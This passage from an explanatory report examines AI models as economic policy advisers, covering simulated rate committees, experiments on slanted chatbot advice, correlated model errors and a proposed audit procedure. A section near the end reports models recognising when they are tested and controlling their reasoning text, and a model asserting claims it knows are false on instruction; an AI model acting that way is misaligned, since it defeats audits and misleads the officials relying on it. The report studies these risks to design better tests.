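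He also pointed out that real committees decide more than a rate, such as what to say about future rates and whether to buy or sell bonds. When members disagree only about the rate, the median position can defeat any other in a majority vote. If they also disagree about what to say about future rates, there may be no such position, and the voting model then has no clear answer to compare with the discussion. The simulated members also all receive the same economic data and reports, whereas real members may read different sources and come to the meeting with different beliefs.

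### How an assumption becomes an interest rate

The simulation is more useful for tracing how an assumption affects a decision, because researchers can change one thing and rerun the meeting. In one experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair invented a period of rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, then replaced four of the 12 committee members. After four meetings, the committee had raised its rate to 4.06% when the replacements were past policymakers known for wanting higher rates (hawks), and cut it to 2.38% when they were known for wanting lower rates (doves). With the actual members of mid-2026, the simulated committee ended at 2.96%.

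The model and the economic data were the same each time. At the first meeting, the four hawks preferred an average rate of 3.75% and the four doves 3.38%, a difference of 0.37 percentage points. Each later meeting started from the rate set at the previous one, and the gap between the committees grew to 1.68 percentage points. A ministry that tested an adviser on a single decision could see a small difference in priorities and miss how much it would matter over a year.

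Changing the simulated committee's official goal had little effect on its decisions. When the researchers told it to pursue only inflation during the 2021–22 inflation surge, it set rates about 0.06 percentage points higher per meeting than under the Fed's real mandate. They attribute the small difference partly to the Fed's habit of moving gradually. The result comes from one model and one set of instructions, but it suggests that a central bank can't assume an AI adviser will follow a mandate just because its instructions contain one.

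Political demands did influence the members. In another experiment, the president wanted a rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair's proposal reflected this, the other members outvoted the chair and the result hardly changed. When every member heard about the demand, the final rate fell by about 0.10 points, even though the demand contained no economic news. A public demand for a higher rate raised it by a similar amount. The simulation can't show whether real committees would behave this way or whether GPT-4o tends to move towards any opinion in its prompt, as the chatbots in AlgorithmWatch's small tests may have done.

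Discussion mainly produced agreement. Removing either the discussion round on the economy or the chair's opening summary raised dissent by about 40% without making the forecasts significantly worse. The average error was 8.3 basis points with the full discussion and 8.0 with none. A minister who consults a panel of AI advisers should therefore not treat their final consensus as extra evidence.

Simulated committee members that share a model can share a mistake that none of them will challenge. For 2022, the simulated committee kept raising rates by half a point when the Fed was raising them by three-quarters. For March 2020, it chose a rate of 0.78%, while the Fed cut almost to zero. The members probably all assumed that central banks move in modest steps, which is usually true but not in emergencies. These comparisons treat the Fed's decisions as correct, but the Fed can also move too slowly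 or too far.

None of this shows how a real member would vote. Kevin Warsh, whom the administration nominated in January 2026 to lead the Fed, has long criticized inflation but has recently argued for rate cuts. In earlier drafts, the simulated Warsh sided with members who wanted lower rates. In the July 2026 version, which describes him more fully, the simulated Warsh recommends a rate of 3.64%, close to the middle of the committee.

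## Whether biased advice changes what people decide

An embedded assumption affects policy only if it influences the decisions of the people who read the advice. A finance minister can reject a memo, ask for another or adopt only part of it. Several experiments measure how much slanted advice from an AI model sways people, though most tested members of the public rather than the officials who write budgets.

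### Dividing a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to play a city mayor. Each participant divided leftover funds among four services, discussed the plan with a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo) and submitted a final version. Hidden instructions gave the chatbot a liberal slant for some participants, a conservative slant for others and a neutral stance for the rest. Nobody told the participants that the chatbot might be biased.

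The largest shifts came from people whose chatbot leaned the opposite way to their party:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot (points of budget share) | Republicans with the liberal chatbot (points of budget share) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

The Democrats moved about 8% of the budget out of education and welfare after a short chat. The figures compare each person's first and final plans, but people who used the neutral chatbot also changed their plans. Measured against that group, four of the eight shifts are statistically significant: education for both parties, veterans for the Democrats, and public safety for the Republicans.

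Noticing the bias did not detectably protect people from it. About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their choices shifted about as much as those of people who did not. People who said they knew more about AI than most moved less in a few comparisons, but that evidence is weak. Neither noticing the bias nor knowing about AI was randomly assigned, and the sample could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

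The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal version stressed fairness and vulnerable residents. An official who checked such advice might find no factual errors in it.

### Two models, two recommendations

Fisher and colleagues told their chatbot to be partisan, which probably made it more slanted than a model a ministry would buy. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, used a difference that arose without such an instruction. They gave two OpenAI models the same table of 11 pension products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one. The researchers asked 400 South Korean employees to allocate a hypothetical pension, then showed each of them one of the two recommendations and let them revise their choice.

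To measure the influence of the advice, they placed every portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation is 0 and the risky one is 1:

pass-through = average final position after risky advice − average final position after cautious advice

Pass-through was 0.37. It would have been 1 if everyone had copied the advice and 0 if everyone had ignored it. Most people (81%) revised their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

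Suppose one model advises a ministry to cut the deficit by 1% of GDP and another advises a cut of 3%. If officials gave the advice as much weight as the pension savers did, the ministry's final plan would differ by about 0.7% of GDP depending on which model it used. Officials may well give advice more or less weight, so this figure only indicates the scale of the effect.

### Persuasion on policy questions

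Larger experiments have tested models that try to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

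Ministers read memos more often than they debate with chatbots, and a 200-word written message had a smaller effect than a conversation did, at about 7 points. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a memo full of figures could be more convincing and less reliable.

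People rarely set out to debate politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

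The subject never came up for 40% of the people in the covert group, but that explains only part of the gap. On a broader index of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Even if all of it came from the 60% who were exposed, their average shift was only about 0.06, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

An official who asks a model about a tax cut has already raised the subject, so a smaller test in the same study is more relevant. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to give either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers to a direct question therefore had less effect than open persuasion, but far more than occasional remarks.

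### Officials and forecasters

Researchers have hardly tested how biased AI advice affects officials. No known experiment has had finance ministry or central bank staff make a recommendation after receiving slanted economic advice from a model. A trial with 94 Sri Lankan officials that began in August 2026 will measure their attitudes and their use of an AI platform, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026). The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* looked at productivity, safety and staff outcomes.

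The closest evidence from professionals concerns welfare rules. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits difficult questions about food aid. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. A chatbot that was almost always correct raised this by 27 percentage points, and one that was right only 53–73% of the time still raised it by 8 points. But on the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

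The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when all the chatbot's suggestions were correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. They evidently struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones, even though every question had a correct answer in the rules. Economists advising on a budget usually have no such answer to check against.

Civil servants do not necessarily trust a machine more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, showed 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm at the Dutch tax authority, which may have made participants unusually wary. It also did not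 involve an LLM.

Evidence on skilled forecasters is inconclusive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards language models' answers, but their growing accuracy accounted for the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also used later models, such as GPT-4o, which the forecasters could not have consulted in early 2023.

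### Automation bias and what reduces it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors it causes. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as copying an inflated fiscal multiplier into a budget forecast. An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag, such as failing to consider taxes because a machine-written memo on closing the deficit never mentions them.

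Showing the AI's reasoning often fails to protect people from biased advice. Choi and colleagues attached a short rationale to half of their recommendations, and it made no detectable difference to pass-through. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase over-reliance. If that holds for economic advice, a line such as "this assumes a multiplier of 1.5" should help an official more than three paragraphs defending the conclusion.

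There is less evidence that warnings help. In the city budget task, noticing the bias did not protect participants, which is discouraging, but nobody had warned them in advance or told them which way the chatbot leaned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy, and notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

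Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. Participants in both the budget and the pension experiments chose on their own first, and the advice still shifted their choices.

A second opinion helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about city services. After seeing recommendations from two AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement and the rest to the systems. If an official who started with the correct fiscal multiplier did the same, and both systems overstated it by 0.6, the official's final estimate would be 0.4 too high. If one system were 0.6 too high and the other 0.6 too low, and the official trusted them equally, the errors would cancel.

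### When advisers make the same mistakes

Suppose five advisers answer a yes/no question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the minister follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If a minister's five advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the other four advisers add nothing to the first. If they err together on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time.

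Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection and 42% on the other. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

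Newer models still have this problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, all of them failed on the same problem 5.2% of the time. A statistical model that allowed for correlated errors had predicted 2.3%.

A ministry might hope to avoid shared errors by buying its second model from another developer. For two advisers with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors, the formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reduces to:

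chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

In one test, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two advisers who are each wrong 20% of the time, that would reduce the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%, while full independence would reduce it to 4%. Gorbett and colleagues found that the benefit of mixing families was small and inconsistent, because it depends on how often each model errs as well as how similar the models are. Mixing can still help when the models make demonstrably different errors. For forecasting, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that a fixed budget was best split among several models, including a specially trained one whose forecasts differed from the rest.

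None of these tests covers fiscal or monetary policy, but models also agreed with one another far more than economists did on the Clark Center's policy propositions. For forecasts of world events, Spiro reports an error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. That gap is probably overstated because Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

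Shared errors could also mislead a central bank through financial markets. Suppose the bank's AI assistant and traders' models all assume that a rise in inflation will fade quickly. Bond prices will then reflect low expected inflation, and the bank may take them as independent support for its forecast. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites evidence that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with traders relying on common models but does not prove it. OMFIF adds that models trained on similar data may steady markets in quiet periods, but their behaviour in volatile ones is uncertain.

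### Committees, staff review and human bias

A recommendation to a finance minister or a rate-setting committee normally passes through several people who can object. Staff compare it with other forecasts, committee members may publish their dissent, and a person remains accountable for the decision. Participants in the experiments mostly decided alone, within minutes and with little at stake, so the results may overstate how much slanted advice would change policy.

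Human advisers are also biased and persuasive. In 2010, European forecasters shared a mistaken view of multipliers without using LLMs. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) found that people and methods anchored to the calm decades before 2008 were worse at anticipating the inflation of 2021 than those that drew on longer experience. In an experiment with 5,267 people on issues including the minimum wage, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found a chatbot no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video.

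How well review protects against biased advice depends on whether the reviewers think independently. If they all consult the same model, they may share its mistakes, as the simulated rate committees seemed to. AlgorithmWatch warns that a chatbot's advice can also reach a minister without anyone examining its trade-offs. Human advisers who pass on a model's advice may even make it more convincing. An Ontario regulator found that investors were most likely to follow advice from a human adviser who used AI, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*.

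### What a fair comparison would need

In a fair test, researchers would ask working officials to do a familiar task, such as recommending a deficit target from a set of forecasts. They would randomly assign each official a human adviser, an AI adviser or no adviser. They would also vary one assumption in the advice, such as whether the fiscal multiplier is 0.5 or 1.5, and label some human memos as AI-written and some AI memos as human-written, to separate the effect of the source from that of the text. The recommendations would then go through the usual comments, redrafting and committee vote, and the researchers would record how much of the difference in recommendations remained after each stage.

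They would also need to know how wrong each kind of adviser usually is. If human advisers typically misjudge the multiplier by 0.6 and officials adopt half of that error, the officials' estimate is off by 0.3. An AI adviser that misjudges it by only 0.4 leads to the same 0.3 error if officials adopt three-quarters of its mistake.

A test for correlated error would need several committees at once, some sharing one AI adviser and others using different advisers, to see whether their mistakes cancel out. Researchers have already put randomised economic scenarios to senior German officials, so recruiting such people is possible. Recruiting enough of them is harder, because each committee produces only one decision, however many members it has.

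## How to audit an AI adviser before it is used

An assumption audit is a documented test that measures an adviser's embedded assumptions and compares them with a benchmark declared in advance. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, on different models and for their own purposes. No finance ministry or central bank is known to have combined them to test an adviser it planned to use, so the procedure below is partly a summary of existing methods and partly a proposal.

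| Step | What the testers do | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Write down the mandate, targets, fiscal rules or range of expert views that the adviser should match | Proposal: mandates exist but rarely state a weight as a number |
| 2. Goal weights | Vary a policy's outcomes by several amounts and record the model's choices | In part: Chupilkin's main test gave each outcome only two values |
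| 3. Causal beliefs | Compare the effects the model predicts with published estimates | Direction, yes; size, for only a few quantities |
| 4. Baseline | Ask for dated facts about the present economy | In part |
| 5. Memos | Set realistic tasks and have blind readers record which options and costs each memo omits | Proposal: AI developers run related tests with AI graders |
| 6. Variation | Change the wording, language, role and order | Yes, but mostly one at a time and rarely the language |
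| 7. Whole system | Repeat the tests with the ministry's own instructions and documents | In part, by developers on their own products |
| 8. Publication | Publish the results and repeat the audit after every model update | Developers do this for their own tests |

### Declaring the benchmark

Testers can't pass or fail an adviser until someone has defined which answers are acceptable. Existing mandates and rules do this only in part. A 2% inflation target doesn't specify how many jobs the government would give up to reach it, and Finland's debt brake sets how fast debt must fall but not how much unemployment the government would accept to reduce it. The ministry has to write down these missing trade-offs, using ranges if it can't agree on single numbers. It should also date the document before testing begins, because officials who have already chosen a product will be tempted to adjust the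 ranges to fit it.

Ministers may refuse to publish a figure that their opponents could quote. Instead, they and their senior officials could answer the same scenarios as the model, and the spread of their answers could serve as the range. Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers who use a model to simulate human answers need validation data from at least some real people. An audit of goal weights also needs such data to show whether the model gives more weight to unemployment than the minister does.

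An AI adviser's causal beliefs should be compared with published estimates that cover more than one kind of economic period, because the IMF's pre-crisis averages were a poor guide to Europe after 2010.

### Weights, beliefs and the present economy

Scenarios for measuring how much weight an AI adviser gives each goal need at least three or four values for each outcome. Testers can then tell whether its recommendations shift with every extra point of debt or only in response to the well-known threshold of 90% of GDP.

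To test causal beliefs, the testers would ask the adviser for an estimate and a range, such as how much output changes over two years if a government cuts spending by 1% of GDP. They would then change the conditions, for example from an economy where the central bank can cut interest rates to one where rates are already near zero. They should check both how much the adviser's estimate changes and whether each estimate falls within the range of published estimates.

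An audit of a model's baselines needs questions whose answers depend on the date, such as the latest unemployment rate or the tariffs now in force. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, with training data ending in June. If a ministry used it to prepare a budget in December, the model would have no information about the past five months unless it looked up the figures or someone supplied them.

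Anthropic has run a test like this on election news. It asked more than 200 questions about the US midterms, each in three wordings, and counted how often its models searched the web. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. An economic version should also check the figure in the final answer, since a model can search and still give an outdated number.

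### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A finance ministry wants an AI adviser to rank budget options. The minister declares that lowering unemployment by one point is worth between 4 and 8 extra points on the debt ratio. The testers write 100 scenarios by combining four policies with five unemployment rates (4% to 8%) and five debt ratios (60% to 100%). The model scores every scenario from 0 to 100, and the testers repeat each one 100 times. A regression then gives the model's trade-off:

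trade-off = score lost per point of unemployment ÷ score lost per point of debt = 4.5 ÷ 0.5 = 9

The model's advice implies that lowering unemployment by one point is worth 9 extra points of debt, which is more debt than the minister would accept. Whether the model fails the audit depends on the margin of error, which depends on how the testers count its 10,000 answers.

Asking one voter the same question 100 times reveals a great deal about that voter and almost nothing about the electorate. Repeating one scenario 100 times has the same weakness. It averages out the randomness in the model's answers to that scenario, but any quirk in how the scenario describes the policy affects all 100 answers equally. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average score, is:

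standard error = √(τ² ÷ S + σ² ÷ (S × m))

Here S is the number of scenarios and m the number of repeats of each. σ is how much answers to the same scenario vary, and τ is how much scenarios differ for reasons that the stated outcomes don't explain. More repeats shrink only the second term. If σ is 10 and τ is 8, the results are:

| Scenarios | Repeats of each | Total answers | Standard error of the average score |
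|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.8 |
| 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 0.3 |

The same problem appears in real data. Chupilkin's fiscal stimulus test has 12,800 answers to 128 scenarios. Grouping the answers by scenario, as the paper does, gives a standard error of 0.67 for each effect. I calculate roughly that treating every answer as independent would have given about 0.12, which means the 12,800 answers estimate each effect only about as precisely as 380 independent answers would.

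The ministry in the example decides that the adviser passes if the whole 95% range for its trade-off lies between 4 and 8, and fails if the whole range lies outside those limits. If the range lies only partly within them, the result is inconclusive.

| Test | Estimated trade-off | 95% range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, with all 10,000 answers wrongly treated as independent | 9.0 | 8.5 to 9.5 | Fail |
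| The same answers, grouped by scenario | 9.0 | 6.0 to 12.0 | Inconclusive |
| 900 new scenarios, 10 repeats each, grouped by scenario | 10.0 | 8.8 to 11.2 | Fail |

The first result happens to agree with the last, but the evidence at that stage did not support it. The third test settles the question with fewer answers than the first because it covers nine times as many scenarios.

This failure would change the advice the minister receives. Suppose a jobs programme would lower unemployment by half a point and add 4.5 points to the debt ratio. The adviser's trade-off of 10 makes that fall in unemployment worth 5 points of debt, so it recommends the programme. Even at the top of the minister's range, the same fall is worth only 4 points, so the minister would reject the programme.

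A full audit would run many such tests, and even a sound adviser could fail some by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The ministry should therefore decide beforehand which failures would rule an adviser out and which would only prompt another test.

### Reading memos for what they omit

An adviser that passes tests of its weights, beliefs and baselines may still write a misleading memo. Ludwig and colleagues use the term "anthropomorphic generalisation" for people's assumption that a model that does well on one task will do well on related ones, as a person would. In an experiment they cite, such expectations predicted other people's performance well but models' performance badly.

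To test the AI adviser's memos, the ministry could give it and several staff economists the same brief and data, for example on closing a deficit of 2% of GDP. Before anyone writes, the testers would agree on a checklist of options, such as income tax, sales tax, pensions, investment and slower repayment, and the costs of each. Readers who don't know who wrote each memo would then mark what is missing. People leave things out too, so an omission that is equally common in the staff memos is little evidence of a problem specific to the AI.

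Readers will sometimes disagree, and paying them to read every memo is expensive. An AI grader could read all the memos while people check a sample, which the testers could then use to correct for the grader's errors. Ludwig and colleagues recommend this method for text analysis in general. Suppose the grader finds no tax option in 30% of 1,000 memos. In a random sample of 100 of them, readers find the omission in 38 and the grader in 31. The grader's rate is therefore about 7 percentage points too low, and adding these to its 30% gives a corrected estimate of 37%.

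### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic already grade long written answers for political slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political positions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 for five faults. One fault, "asymmetric coverage", means stressing one legitimate view or omitting others, which is close to what a ministry needs to detect.

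GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the models more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is less informative than it sounds because most people aren't asking about politics. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), only about 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues.

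Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether one answer is better or the two are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%, and a model's score is its percentage of even-handed pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

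The graders are less reliable than their agreement suggests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, but most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about 82% of pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Using human graders isn't an easy solution, because people agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

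Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, scores Mythos 5.1 at 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user, which finance ministries rarely make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports another slight improvement over Opus 5.

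Anthropic's latest even-handedness score is 99% for three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site could not find the margin of error or the number of prompt pairs used. In its own test, two of the models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, but even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 92%. OpenAI's latest election update, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), refers to its 2025 test and gives no new scores.

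These tests cover little economics. Questions about the economy and work make up about 13% of OpenAI's set, and both companies chose topics from US politics. Neither test varies the stated outcomes of a policy or checks a predicted effect against published estimates.

Even-handedness tests also don't measure an adviser's assumptions. A model that argues equally well for raising interest rates and for holding them, depending on which the user requests, would score 100% for even-handedness. But that score would not show how the model weighs unemployment when a central bank asks it to choose between the two. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, so an official who asks for one side of an argument may well get only that side.

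### Answers that change with the question

Many early studies of political bias in models used multiple-choice questionnaires written for people. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, later studies still found a lean to the left, but also found that the earlier questionnaires had exaggerated it and that small changes in format could move a model's position substantially. OpenAI makes a related objection, that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of how people use a chatbot.

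Testers need to try several wordings to find out whether a result depends on the wording. Lee and colleagues asked 16 models about the effects of economic policies, using five wordings of their questions. Under every wording, the models were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention, by 7.4 to 9.6 percentage points for commercial models and 13.1 to 14.6 for open ones. But Mistral Small 3.1's generosity in the dictator game depended on whether it was playing or advising.

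Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since four wordings, three languages, three roles and two orders make 72 versions of each scenario. Testers can instead pick one version of each scenario at random and estimate the effect of each change by regression, as they do for unemployment and debt. Language deserves particular attention because a ministry in Madrid or Seoul can't assume that results in English apply to its own memos. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear across regions, while Anthropic says it did not assess politics outside the United States.

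The ministry should set a limit on this variation too. In the worked example, an adviser whose trade-off is 3 in one wording and 9 in another should fail, even though its average of 6 is in the middle of the minister's range.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may answer differently than it would in ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), finding no failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because it showed signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI looks for what it calls verbalised metagaming, in which the model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it. This method can't detect a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning.

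Economic choice experiments are easy for a model to recognize as tests. Chupilkin's prompt, for example, included the words "You are answering an academic survey" and described an unnamed "Country X". No known study has checked whether a model weights inflation differently when it treats a prompt as a survey, and the system cards mostly cover safety tests, so the size of this problem for economic advice is unknown.

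To measure whether an AI adviser answers differently when it is openly tested, a ministry could hide some test scenarios in ordinary work. The testers would take real briefs from past years, change the figures and send them through the software that officials use, mixed in with routine requests. They would also send the same briefs openly as a test. If the answers to the disguised briefs imply a trade-off of 10 and the answers to the open ones imply 6, the ministry should rely on the figure of 10.

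The model's explanations cannot replace such comparisons. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning text, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Auditors can check a stated reason by changing it. If a memo rejects a tax cut because debt is 95% of GDP, they can submit the same brief with debt at 60%. If the recommendation stays the same, the debt level did not decide it.

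### Testing the system the ministry will use

The ministry will use a model with standing instructions, its own documents and perhaps a search tool, and any of these can change the advice. Anthropic reports its even-handedness scores with and without the instructions used on its consumer app, and notes that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards for even-handedness, so the scores may not apply to an adviser that a ministry buys from a contractor. OpenAI left web search out of its test.

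Instructions to make false claims are a particular risk. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. If a contractor told the model to describe the ministry's growth forecast as the consensus view, it might comply even after reading conflicting forecasts.

To test how the documents influence the advice, auditors could prepare three versions of the background file, identical except that they cite fiscal multipliers of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and record how much the recommendation changes. Some change is desirable, because an adviser should use the evidence it receives. But if the advice follows whichever multiplier the file cites, the person who assembles the file is choosing the policy.

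Nearly all of this requires only the model's answers, which any customer can see. With access to the weights, the numbers inside the model, testers can see how close the model came to choosing another option, which is more precise than inferring it from repeated answers. Anthropic lacked this access when it used GPT-5 as a grader, and had to work from the chosen answers alone. Published weights also let a ministry keep an exact copy of the model and rerun an old test years later.

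Knowing what a model was trained on also matters when testers judge its forecasts of past events. Ludwig and colleagues found that GPT-4o had apparently memorised many financial headlines and the text of congressional bills word for word. For this kind of work, they recommend open models with documented training data or a clear cut-off date.

### Publishing the result and repeating the audit

A useful audit report would give the benchmark, the exact model version, the instructions, the scenarios and every result with its margin of error, including inconclusive ones. Anthropic released its full set of prompts so that others could check and improve the test, but published scenarios may end up in the next model's training data. A ministry could publish most of its scenarios, keep a random third private, and compare results on the two sets at the next audit. If a model does much better on the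 published scenarios, it was probably trained on them.

An update can change any of the results, even if the product keeps its name and instructions. Repeating the whole audit each time would be slow, but the scenarios and factual questions run automatically. The ministry could rerun those at every update and bring back the memo readers only if a key figure has moved by more than its margin of error. Its contract would need to guarantee notice of updates and enough time to test them before officials start using them.

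### What to do after a failure

The easiest remedy is to give the adviser new instructions. In the worked example, the ministry could tell it to treat one point of unemployment as worth six points of debt, then run the 900 scenarios again. A number is easier to test than a general request to respect the mandate, which had little effect on the simulated Federal Reserve committee. The new trade-off also has to hold when the wording changes and in full memos, since a model may apply the rule in a short scenario but not in a ten-page draft.

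Retraining changes a model more deeply, but it requires the developer's help or an open model. Buchanan and Foster showed that it can bring an open model's attitude to risk close to a chosen target. Developers also train models for neutrality, which is a different aim. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, and calls the process experimental. This may reduce partisan language, but a neutral tone would make it harder to notice that a model gives unemployment the wrong weight. Because retraining can also change other behaviour, the ministry would have to repeat the entire audit afterwards.

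Officials can compare recommendations from several models to see where the advice depends on the model. Suppose three models have trade-offs of 5, 10 and 11. A minister who sees all three recommendations on the jobs programme will notice that they disagree and can ask why. A majority vote would hide the disagreement and approve the programme, because two of the three models put too much weight on unemployment. However, models often share mistakes, and comparing them won't reveal a mistake they all make.

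Narrowing the model's task is probably the best remedy for a wrong goal weight. The model would estimate each option's effect on unemployment and debt, and staff would apply the minister's weight in a spreadsheet. At six points of debt per point of unemployment, the jobs programme's half-point cut in unemployment is worth 3 points of debt. The programme would add 4.5 points of debt, so it ranks below doing nothing. This removes the model's weight from the ranking, but the ranking still depends on the model's causal assumptions. If the model wrongly predicted that the programme would lower unemployment by a full point, the benefit would come out at 6 points and the programme would rank above doing nothing.

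Some failures should rule out using the adviser for recommendations. One is a trade-off that keeps moving outside the acceptable range when testers reword the question, because no single correction would fix it. Another is the supplier changing the model without notice, because the audit would then cover a system the ministry no longer uses.

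## Who should audit, under what rules, and the objections

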